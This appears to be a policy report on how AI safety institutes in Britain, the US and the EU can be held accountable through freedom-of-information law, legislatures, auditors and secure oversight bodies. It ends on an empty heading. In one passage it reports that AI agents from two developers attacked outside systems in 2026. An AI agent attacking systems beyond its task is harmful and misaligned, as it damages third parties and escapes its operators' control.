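The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and a requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. The Act has nine exemptions but no general public interest test like the British one. Since 2016, however, to withhold records an agency has usually had to show that it can reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects.

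Four exemptions matter most for a request to NIST for CAISI's results on an American model.

| Exemption | What it covers | How it might apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified information | Strong for the new classified cyber tests; no use for results that nobody has classified |
| 3 | Information that another law protects | Possible if CAISI tested under a formal research agreement |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and confidential commercial information obtained from someone outside government | Strong for technical details from the developer; weaker for CAISI's own scores |
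| 5 | Internal advice and drafts | Useful for withholding recommendations made before a decision |

Exemption 1 applies only if an official with the right authority has classified the result, and the classification rules forbid classifying information to avoid embarrassment. But judges rarely overrule an agency's view of what would damage national security. CAISI's own evaluations are supposed to be unclassified, so the exemption should cover little of its older work. It will cover much more if the most important tests now happen inside the process the June order created.

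In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made Exemption 4 easier to use. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had requested Department of Agriculture data on how much each store received in food stamp payments. Courts had generally asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

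AI developers can meet those conditions fairly easily, because they keep the details of unreleased models private and an access agreement can include a promise of confidentiality. But the exemption covers only information obtained from a person outside the federal government, and CAISI produces its scores itself. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in 2010, when Bloomberg requested records of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans. It held that the details of those loans were not information obtained from the borrowers. A developer could reply that a score reveals something about its confidential model, and a court might accept this if the model is unreleased. The argument is weak once anyone can use the model and run similar tests.

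Exemption 3 could close this gap for the government. A federal law on cooperative research agreements lets agencies withhold results of joint work for up to five years, even those produced by government scientists, if the results would count as confidential commercial information had they come from the company. CAISI has signed such an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. If its agreements with developers take the same form, a requester could wait five years for a model's scores, by which time the model may no longer be in use, so the form of those agreements is worth asking about first. NIST would struggle to claim secrecy for anything on the page the Commerce Department took down, because the department had already published it.

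Within the White House, the Act covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but courts have ruled that it does not cover the National Security Council, which advises the President. If decisions about models move from NIST to advisers the Act doesn't cover, requesters may lose access to the records even when nothing in them is classified. The five senators raised a related problem, which is that requesters can't obtain records of instructions given by phone and never written down. They asked how officials record the changes they tell developers to make to a model, including informal requests made under threat of export controls.

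## The European AI Office and its legal duties

The European AI Office belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Unlike the British and American institutes, it is also a regulator. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, gives it powers over developers. The Act also sets out what the office must keep confidential and what it must report. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the office within its own organisation and so answers for it to the European Parliament.

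### What it can demand from developers

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires a developer to write and anything else needed to check the developer's compliance. The Commission must give its reasons and a deadline, and it can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can also test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other means, including the source code. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it may test a model only if the developer's documents were not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a risk of large-scale harm. A warning from the office's scientific panel of 60 independent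 experts can prompt such an investigation.

A developer that refuses to cooperate with AISI faces no legal penalty. In the EU, refusal can lead to a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. However, the AI Act does not require the AI Office to test or approve a model before release.

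### How enforcement began

Developers of the most advanced models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year. It therefore still lacked enforcement powers in spring 2026, when it wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had offered access to one of its new models. *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. By then AISI, which has no legal powers, had tested Mythos Preview and published the results.

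The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, but left Articles 91 and 92 unchanged. It also widened the office's powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. When the same company makes both the model and the system, as with many chatbots, the office is now usually the only enforcer. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data and question staff.

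The amendment also requires the office to publish its decision when it finds that a system breaks the Act, or when it makes a company's promises about a system binding. The publication must include the company's name and any penalty. This duty also seems to cover decisions to close a case without finding a breach. Article 92 has no similar duty for tests of models.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Developers of the riskiest models got extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). These details are public partly because Mätzler's firm represents developers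 in dealings with the office.

The Commission still prefers to start with private talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August" because these talks would continue and perhaps intensify. It would use its legal powers where talking was not enough.

### Confidentiality and reports to Parliament

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code and the purpose of its inspections and investigations (RGPD, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Officials must also delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose (Springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). This protects companies from leaks, but it could leave a later investigator with less evidence of how the office reached a decision.

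The Commission must also report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The table lists the main reports in the European Commission's *Article 112*.

| Subject | Due | Does the article require publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | No |
| Whether to improve supervision and governance, among other changes | By 2 August 2028, then every four years | No |
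| How the AI Office functions and whether it has enough powers and resources | By 2 August 2028 | No |
| The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency | By 2 August 2029, then every four years | Yes |
| Enforcement of the Act | By 2 August 2031 | No |

The lack of publication duties may not matter much. One of the yearly reports, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, is already on the Council's website, although the Act does not require its publication.

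The report on the AI Office has bigger weaknesses, because the Commission will be assessing part of itself and need not finish until two years after enforcement began. Article 112 also does not require the report to include how many models the office tested, what it found or whether developers fixed the problems. Still, the Commission has a legal deadline for assessing the office, whereas no law requires British ministers to report on AISI.

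### Scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Ombudsman

The European Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees have a joint working group that monitors how the Commission applies the Act. Any member of the Parliament can also send the Commission a written question, which it is supposed to answer within six weeks, or three if the question has priority.

MEPs discussed Mythos with officials from the Commission, the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency in spring 2026. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic had declined an invitation to meet MEPs, reportedly because it came at short notice. The Commission said in May that it had not yet discussed access to the model. The officials could describe their talks with Anthropic, but if the Commission's statement was accurate, they had no test results of their own to share.

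The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy their models use, but the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, seemed to exempt them in some cases. When an MEP complained, the Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The MEP then went to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to explain its position and to meet her office by 20 March, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

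Campaigners have used the same route. Euronews (2025) reported that in June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint alleging that consultancies helping the Commission with the code had conflicts of interest. In a separate inquiry into technical standards for AI, Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission for documents and promised not to disclose confidential ones without its agreement.

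The Ombudsman can therefore read papers that a complainant can't, but she can only recommend a remedy, whereas Britain's Information Commissioner can order disclosure. These complaints were about how the Commission makes and interprets rules, and none was about whether the office had tested a particular model properly.

### Requests for documents

Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents ask the Commission, Parliament and Council for documents. The institution has 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. It must refuse if disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies releasing the document. A requester can ask the institution to reconsider, then complain to the Ombudsman or go to court.

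One request about the AI Act shows how long it can take to get access to documents. In April 2023 a non-governmental organisation asked the Commission's trade department for all its correspondence on the proposed Act. According to the European Ombudsman, it had received no reply by June. The Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024) appears to cover the same case. The Ombudsman received the complaint on 13 February 2024. It concerned four documents that the Commission was withholding in whole or in part. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the documents and met Commission officials, who said the Commission would now release more because time had passed. The Ombudsman closed the case as settled on 5 November 2024.

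The organisation got wider access about 19 months after it first asked. By then the Act had been in force for three months, so the documents could still help people understand the law but not influence it.

In December 2025 a researcher asked the AI Office who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice and what they had submitted. The Commission extended its deadline, missed the new one, and in February asked the researcher to settle for 15 documents. The researcher objected that the law contains no such limit and sent a narrower but still long list. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in total.

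A developer's answers to the office would probably be much harder to get. The closest precedent comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Someone asked the Commission for the information TikTok had given it about the 2024 presidential election in Romania. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption that such files are confidential, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents*. Such a presumption lets officials refuse a whole category of documents without assessing each one. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in January 2026.

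If the Commission treats AI Act files the same way, a requester would have to show that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that the public interest in disclosing it outweighs the reasons for withholding it, which is difficult for someone who has not seen the document. A British requester could at least argue that AISI's scores are its own work, but in the EU even the office's own scores could be part of an investigation file.

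### Have legal powers brought openness?

By early December 2026 the AI Office did not appear to have published a test report on any named model, while AISI had published about ten. The office does publish work on how to assess models, such as the European Commission's workshop report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how developers should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. Neither document reports the results of tests on GPT-6 Astra.

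Developers' safety reports mostly stay with the office too. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to give the office a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model the code covers. They also agree to publish summaries of these documents, but only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. A company may also publish a detailed system card, but the public cannot compare it with the confidential report.

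The Commission has been a little more open about incidents. When AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, both companies told the Commission before the public knew, according to officials quoted by Euronext. In November a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission had sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission did not disclose the companies' answers.

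Four months of enforcement is too short to conclude that the office will never publish results. The detailed rules for its evaluations took effect only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A regulator also has a good reason to wait. If it published a bad result before the company could respond, the company could argue that it was denied a fair hearing. This reason is much weaker once the case is over.

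A legal right of access, which British MPs want for AISI, would reduce the institute's need to please developers. But it could also turn test results into evidence in an investigation, giving officials new reasons to keep them confidential. Parliament would therefore need to write a publication duty into the same law, as the EU did for decisions about AI systems.

The office may also learn less from access than it needs to know. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that a model's safety depends partly on decisions about what counts as safe, which evidence is conclusive and when to stop testing. The Act does not require companies to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices that would make them visible without prescribing them. The list could let outsiders compare developers without seeing hazardous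 test data, although companies could fill it in with vague statements. In an open letter that Uuk also describes, civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these declarations.

### Parliamentary questions in Australia, Canada and South Korea

Other countries' parliaments have rules that would make some British refusals harder. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and placed it in its industry department. Senators question each department's officials several times a year at hearings called Senate estimates. A 2009 Senate order requires an official who wants to withhold information to name the public interest at stake, and a minister who upholds the refusal to specify the harm that disclosure would cause. Narayan's "running commentary" answer would probably not meet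 these requirements. Governments still refuse, and the Senate usually responds with political pressure.

In Canada, an MP can require an answer to a written question within 45 days. If the government misses the deadline, a committee must meet to consider the failure. This puts pressure on the government to reply but does not prevent evasive answers, because the Speaker, as in Britain, does not judge them. An MP who asked which models the Canadian AI Safety Institute had tested could still receive an answer that only described the institute's mission.

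South Korea's institute is part of a government-funded research body, and a law in force since January 2026 provides for it. The National Assembly inspects public bodies every autumn and can demand documents from them. They normally cannot refuse solely because the information is an official secret, but a minister can block the release of military, diplomatic or North Korea-related secrets if it would seriously harm national security. This exception might cover a model's score on a biological weapons test, but almost certainly not the number of models the institute has tested.

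## What auditors have examined

Public auditors can read an AI safety institute's papers directly, while members of parliament mostly have to ask for them. Yet no auditor in Britain, the United States or the EU appears to have published a report on what an institute's tests achieved. Auditors have audited the accounts of the departments that fund the institutes and examined other programmes in those departments.

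### What an auditor can do

Gareth Davies heads the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public auditor. He has legal authority to report directly to Parliament on how departments spend public money, and he and his staff are independent of government (National Audit Office, 2024). By law he can see any document a department holds that he reasonably needs for an audit, and he can require officials to explain it. His staff could therefore read AISI's test reports, its access agreements and its emails with developers, which ministers can usually keep from a select committee.

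In a financial audit, the NAO checks that a department's accounts are accurate and that the money went where Parliament intended. In a performance audit, which it calls a value for money study, it examines what the money achieved. If AISI paid a laboratory £2 million to help test models' knowledge of chemistry, a financial auditor would check the contract, the payment and the entry in the accounts, which could all be in order even if the tests were useless. A performance auditor would examine whether the tests found anything and whether a developer acted on it.

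The National Audit Office (NAO) does not question the aims of government policy, according to its *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25* (2025), so it would be unlikely to tell Parliament to make testing compulsory. But it could report how often developers had refused access, and how much staff time AISI had lost as a result.

### AISI's budget and accounts

AISI's published budget plan is £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Those four years total £240 million, the amount AISI got in the 2025 Spending Review out of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Some of AISI's money goes to outside scientists through grants, which UK AISI puts at more than £15 million.

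DSIT described the budget as enough to "maintain current operations". That looks optimistic, because a flat £60 million will buy less each year as prices rise, and good tests are becoming more expensive. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Unless it gets more money or becomes more efficient, AISI will have to test fewer models, test them less thoroughly or cut its research.

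AISI's actual spending is harder to find. DSIT warned that its planned figures were only a guide, because it might move money between years and programmes. In its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) repeated the £240 million, but the table of main spending areas has no line for AISI. The smallest item listed is the Geospatial Commission, at £158.7 million. The omission probably has more to do with size than secrecy, since AISI's planned budget was less than 0.5% of the £15.5 billion that the department and its public bodies spent.

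AISI's small size also limits what a financial audit can show about it. The National Audit Office issued a clean opinion on DSIT's 2024–25 accounts, meaning Davies thought they gave "a true and fair view" of the department's finances. Auditors look for errors big enough to mislead a reader, and for large public bodies they often set that threshold at around 1% of spending. For DSIT that would have been about £142 million, more than twice AISI's planned budget for the following year. Auditors do check smaller sums, but a clean opinion on the whole department is weak evidence about AISI.

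The annual report has little more on performance. DSIT repeated the usual totals for models tested and technical staff, and mentioned the Trends Report and access agreements with the major developers, but gave no figures for what changed as a result. It put AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that outcome is the percentage of adults who recently came across potentially harmful content online, which could stay the same however much work AISI did.

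DSIT also listed the ten main risks it faced at the end of March 2026. None was about AISI losing access to models or harming someone during a test. Both happened within seven weeks of the report's publication on 14 July. DSIT may have recorded these risks in a lower-level register that it did not publish, and an auditor could check whether it did.

On the day it published the accounts, DSIT (2026) also published a statement on who is accountable for its spending. The statement was soon out of date, because the UK government announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office eight days later. Anyone tracking AISI's spending over several years will now have to use two departments' accounts.

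### The nearest British audits

The National Audit Office (NAO) does not seem to be planning a study of AISI. In mid-November 2026, the schedule in its *Work in progress* ran to autumn 2027, and the most closely related title was "AI and productivity in government". That fits *The NAO's AI strategy*, which concentrates on how public bodies use AI.

The National Audit Office (NAO) has limited staff and tends to examine areas of high spending. *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), for example, examined spending that included a national supercomputer with an estimated cost of £750 million. The NAO found that progress had been too slow and that the existing machine would close 13 months before its replacement was ready (*UK research infrastructure better reflects national priorities but university maintenance lags*). AISI costs far less, but ministers rely on its tests in place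 of any system for approving models before release, so its budget is a poor guide to how much damage a failure could do.

Secrecy is not a good reason not to examine AISI either, because the NAO already examines security programmes and publishes its criticisms. According to ITPro's *NAO slams mismanaged national cyber security programme*, the NAO found that the Cabinet Office had never made a business case for the government's £1.9 billion National Cyber Security Programme, and so had little idea how much money it would need. The NAO's current schedule also includes studies of military drones and of Prevent, the counter-terrorism programme.

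The main report on AI so far from the National Audit Office (NAO), *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), examined how well the government had organised itself to use AI in public services. According to the NAO's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, the government's draft strategy did not yet set out who was responsible for delivery, where the money would come from or how to measure progress. The NAO recommended an ambitious programme backed by a realistic plan.

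The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of up to 16 MPs that examines value for money, published its own report on the subject in 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. In May 2026 DSIT's top official wrote to the committee about six of its recommendations. He promised to carry out all six but postponed most of the deadlines from early 2026 to the autumn or later, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026). This is slow, but the department had to give a date for each recommendation and explain any delay. AISI has never had to do this for an auditor's recommendations, because no auditor has made any about its tests.

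The most useful model for an audit of AISI is probably the NAO's July 2024 report on the UK Space Agency, which also belonged to DSIT's group of bodies. The NAO praised the government for bringing many interests together in one space strategy, but found that DSIT had not made clear what the agency was supposed to deliver or by when, and that the agency's arrangements for planning, monitoring and evaluating its work were not good enough. It recommended that DSIT publish a map of which public body was responsible for what. The government later merged the agency into DSIT, which it said would remove duplication.

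Three of the questions behind that report carry over to AISI:

- Have ministers told AISI what to achieve, and by when? Its yearly reviews contain no measurable target.
- Does AISI check whether its work made a difference? Ministers have published no count of the changes that followed its findings.
- Who does what? AISI shares its subjects with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the defence laboratory, so two bodies could do the same test, or each could assume that the other had done it.

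### American and European auditors

Two American auditors could examine CAISI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) is part of the department but must by law keep both the secretary and Congress informed, according to its *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026). The OIG has authority over all of the department's programmes, contracts and grants (Commerce OIG, 2026), which include CAISI's.

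The inspector general does audit NIST. One recently begun audit will examine whether recipients of NIST manufacturing grants followed the terms of their awards, according to Commerce OIG. This is close to a financial audit. Another, more like a performance audit, concerns the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of known software flaws. Smith (2026) reports in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* that the inspector general found that NIST was struggling with a growing backlog, had no sustainable process for managing the database, and had gaps in its planning and coordination. NIST responded that it was carrying out reforms.

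An auditor could examine CAISI's handling of weaknesses in AI models in much the same way, by finding out how many are waiting for attention and how long each one takes. But users of the database can see its backlog and complain about it, whereas hardly anyone outside CAISI would know if it took three months to tell a developer about a jailbreak.

The GAO's recent work on AI has less to do with CAISI's tests. *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements with effects across the federal government, but the list does not show whether anyone carried them out well. *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI and told them to learn more systematically from past purchases. A bill before the U.S. Congress has a section on CAISI and calls for a progress report, but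 the GAO study it would order is about obstacles to innovation.

CAISI may get much more money. NIST requested an extra $17 million for AI in the 2027 financial year, partly to expand the center. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors legislation to give CAISI a legal basis, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He may be right, but Congress would be deciding on a tenfold increase without an independent account of what CAISI had achieved with $10 million a year.

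An audit could also become harder to arrange. The June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a leading role in classified cyber tests, and the Commerce inspector general has no authority over the NSA, which has its own inspector general. Three of CAISI's senior officials were due to move to the White House, which has no inspector general.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the Commission spends the EU budget, published a special report in May 2024 on the EU's efforts to build up its AI industry. According to Heise's *EU Court of Auditors*, the auditors found that the Commission had done a lot since 2018 but had not coordinated its measures well with those of member states, and that the EU had not sped up investment enough to catch up with the world's leading companies. The auditors also criticised the poor monitoring of EU-funded projects and the lack of a measurable investment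 goal, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*.

The report could not cover the AI Office's enforcement because the Commission was just setting up the office at the time. The European Court of Auditors has since published a report on detecting and responding to cybersecurity incidents, but apparently none on the office. It may be too early for one, as the office got its enforcement powers only in August 2026. The criticism about monitoring would still be a sensible starting point for an auditor.

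### What a performance audit would need to see

Performance auditors often follow a chain from money and staff, through work and reports, to results. NIST published a paper in 2026 that applies a similar chain to AI standards, from inputs to goals. For an institute, the chain would run from its budget to its tests, the flaws it reports, the flaws developers fix, and finally the harm people avoid. DSIT's annual report covers this chain only as far as the tests and publications.

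| Measure | Records an auditor would need | What AISI or ministers have published | How the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Dates, versions and time spent, plus models AISI asked for and did not get | "Over 30" | A quick check counts the same as a month of work |
| Flaws reported | A log of each flaw, how serious it was and when AISI told the developer | "Dozens" found in work with two developers | Ten trivial flaws look better than one serious one |
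| Flaws fixed | The developer's reply and the result of a retest | No count | The developer may have fixed it anyway |
| Cost per evaluation | Staff time, computing and contractors for each test | Planned total budget | A cheap test may miss the danger |

The public figures cannot replace these records. The government planned about £166 million in funding for AISI up to March 2026, including £100 million for its first two years. Dividing that by 30 models gives roughly £5.5 million per model, but this is nearly meaningless because the same budget also paid for research, grants and free software. AISI would need to record the hours and computing time used for each test. If it does not already do so, auditors could report that as a finding.

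Fixes are the hardest of the four to judge. If AISI reports a jailbreak in March and the developer blocks it in April, the developer's own staff might already have found it in February. An auditor would need to see the emails to know whether AISI's report prompted the fix, but the most revealing ones may be internal to the company, and the NAO has no general right to see those. A retest could at least confirm that the attack no longer works.

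An audit could probably examine only fixes, because nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. Auditors would also struggle to judge whether AISI had chosen the right tests. They would need to hire people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for AISI, the developers, or groups paid by either.

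## Ways to check an institute whose findings stay secret

Judging a testing institute requires knowing whether its findings were right and whether anyone acted on them. The institute can't publish everything, because some findings would help a person make a weapon and others contain a developer's trade secrets. As a result, it seems that nobody can properly hold the institute to account.

But this follows only if the public has to judge the institute. Under Bovens's definition, an institute has to answer to a forum, which can be nine people meeting in private, provided they can see the evidence and ask questions, and the institute can face consequences afterwards. The public then has the smaller task of finding out whether those nine people are doing their job. Governments have faced this problem with intelligence agencies, telecoms equipment and nuclear warheads, with mixed results.

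### A committee that can read secrets

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, each House appoints its own members, but only from people the Prime Minister has nominated after consulting the Leader of the Opposition. Ministers can't serve on the committee. It has vetted staff and secure computers, which ordinary select committees lack.

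The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, so it can already ask the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, about the centre's work with AISI. It can also examine other security work listed in a memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister. AISI was not on that list in December 2025, but the committee and the Prime Minister could agree to add it without a new law.

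Another government unit already has the same gap in its oversight. The Investment Security Unit, which advises on the national security risks of foreign takeovers, moved from the business department to the Cabinet Office, but the Commons business committee remained responsible for scrutinising it. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) objected that the business committee has no routine way to handle classified papers. AISI also moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026, and the business committee's successor now questions it.

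Putting AISI on the list would not guarantee that the ISC could see its secret findings. Under a schedule to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, a minister can refuse the ISC sensitive information on national security grounds. The minister can also refuse anything that it would be proper to withhold from a select committee, for reasons that need not involve security. So a minister who won't show Liam Byrne's committee a developer's commercial secrets could probably keep them from the ISC too. The ISC also faces limits on when it can examine a particular operation, especially one still under way. The memorandum would have to settle whether a test of an unreleased model counts as an operation.

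The Prime Minister sees each ISC report before Parliament does and can have material removed if publishing it would harm the work of the bodies the committee oversees. The committee marks every cut with asterisks, so readers can at least see where something is missing, which they can't do with AISI's tests.

The ISC has published some harsh findings under these rules. In July 2023 it reported that the resources devoted to the threat from China were "completely inadequate", and that until recently the intelligence agencies had not seen countering Chinese interference in Britain as their job. Readers could not see the secret evidence, but they learned that a cross-party group had read it and was worried.

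However, the committee is slow. It began an inquiry into Iran in August 2021 and completed its report in November 2023. Officials were still checking the text and proposing cuts when the 2024 election dissolved the committee, and Parliament did not appoint a new one until that December. The committee sent the report to the Prime Minister on 27 March 2025 and asked for a reply within ten days (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025). The report came out on 10 July (Intelligence and Security Committee, *Press Notice*, 2025), 20 months after the committee had finished it. AISI went from testing o1 to testing Mythos 5 in about the same time.

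The bodies under scrutiny caused some of the delay, because five of them were late submitting some of their disputed cuts to the Iran report. In an earlier annual report, the committee had complained that missed deadlines "severely hampered" its work, as The Independent reported.

The government has also refused to let the ISC question key witnesses, which led the committee to end its inquiry into Britain's part in the American kidnap and torture of terrorist suspects. In 2026 an MP asked whether the committee would get powers to summon witnesses and punish intelligence staff who misled it. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that the current arrangements were fit for purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

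The Cabinet Office employs the ISC's staff and controls its budget, even though the ISC oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. In 2013 the committee was supposed to have about 15 staff. The Cabinet Office cut that to nine for 2024–25, although the bodies the committee oversees were by then spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. The committee accused the Cabinet Office of interference and said it had at times been unable to carry out its legal duties. It also had no room to hire technical experts, whom it would certainly need in order to question AISI.

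The position of the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has since improved. In July 2025 it met the Prime Minister, its first meeting with any Prime Minister in over ten years, and was promised more resources, according to its *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2025). Parallel Parliament records that by April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase the committee wanted and was reviewing the memorandum. But if the ISC took on AISI while the committee's staff still worked for the Cabinet Office, the people checking AISI would work for AISI's own department.

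### An inspector who chooses the files

An inspector can read files directly, whereas a committee mostly hears what officials decide to tell it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has staff who inspect how the intelligence agencies use surveillance powers. The commissioner reports every year to the Prime Minister, who publishes the report without its most sensitive parts.

A commissioner for AISI could pick five of its tests at random and read the transcripts and the emails to developers. The commissioner might then report publicly that AISI had told the developer about a serious flaw within a week in four cases and after two months in the fifth. That would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. AISI is small, so the commissioner would probably need only a few staff.

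Inspectors can still miss problems. In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner's office about serious failings in how it stored and deleted people's data. A tribunal later found that the failings went back to 2014, and inspections in those years had not uncovered them. The commissioner concluded that MI5 had broken the law, and the public saw his criticism only because the campaign group Liberty was suing the government. An inspector of AISI would therefore need a safe way for AISI's staff to report problems, as well as a legal right to see its files.

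### Publishing after a delay

People who find security flaws in software often tell the maker privately and set a date for publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install the fix. By Google's count in 2019, makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws.

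In 2025 Project Zero also began publishing a notice about a week after it reports a flaw. The notice gives the company, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details yet. AISI could do much the same. If readers knew that AISI had reported a weakness in a particular chatbot on 1 March, they could ask the company in June whether it had fixed the weakness.

Project Zero can threaten to publish because it doesn't need the maker's permission to test most products. AISI needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer could require silence in return. Some findings also stay dangerous. A jailbreak stops working once the developer blocks it, but instructions for growing a virus will be just as useful to a terrorist in ten years. A publication deadline therefore suits test scores and weaknesses in safeguards better than it suits a model's answers.

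Even a rule requiring AISI to publish its overall scores after two years would have made a difference. Its biology results for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have come out in November 2026, and those for o1 would be due on 18 December.

### Publishing the plan and the verdict

Britain has published verdicts on a named company's products without publishing the specific flaws found in them. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, owned by the Chinese company Huawei but overseen by GCHQ, examined Huawei's telecoms equipment. An oversight board, later chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, reported on the centre's work every year. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks Huawei's equipment posed to national security were being managed. A year later it reported further serious engineering problems and no material progress on the old ones.

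Phone companies and MPs learned a great deal from those reports, which contained little that attackers could use. The board also had accountants check each year whether the centre was working independently of Huawei, which funded the centre. AISI could commission the same kind of check on its dealings with developers.

The comparison has limits. Huawei had good reason to accept criticism because it wanted to sell equipment to British networks and the government could shut it out. American AI developers have less to lose in Britain. AISI also gives no verdicts on safety, so it would first have to decide what result counts as worrying. It should decide this before running the test, when it doesn't yet know which company the result will embarrass.

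Medical researchers already commit themselves in this way by entering a clinical trial in a public register before it starts and stating what they will measure. Others can also use the register to find missing results. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre used one to check 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law, and found that only 41% had reported on time. AISI could keep a similar register and make each entry public on the day the developer releases the model. An entry would list the subjects tested, the date and the threshold for concern, but none of the questions. This would make it much harder to drop a result without anyone noticing.

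### Scientists who review the methods

A published verdict is unreliable if the test was bad, and MPs, judges and accountants would struggle to tell whether it was. The US government has long used JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearance, to check secret technical work. In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how long the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads last. It agreed with the laboratories that most types would last at least 100 years. The government released this conclusion but kept the details secret, so Congress could discuss whether the country urgently needed new cores without anyone publishing a warhead design.

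JASON depends on government contracts. The Defense Department ended the main one in 2019, and the group kept going because another agency funded it. Reviewers of AISI would need funding that AISI can't cut off.

So far, AISI has announced a review panel (in 2024) and brought in METR after the July 2026 accident. A standing group could regrade a sample of model answers without knowing AISI's marks, or write its own questions and check whether the models' scores were similar. Independent members would be as hard to find as expert auditors.

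### One finding and five audiences

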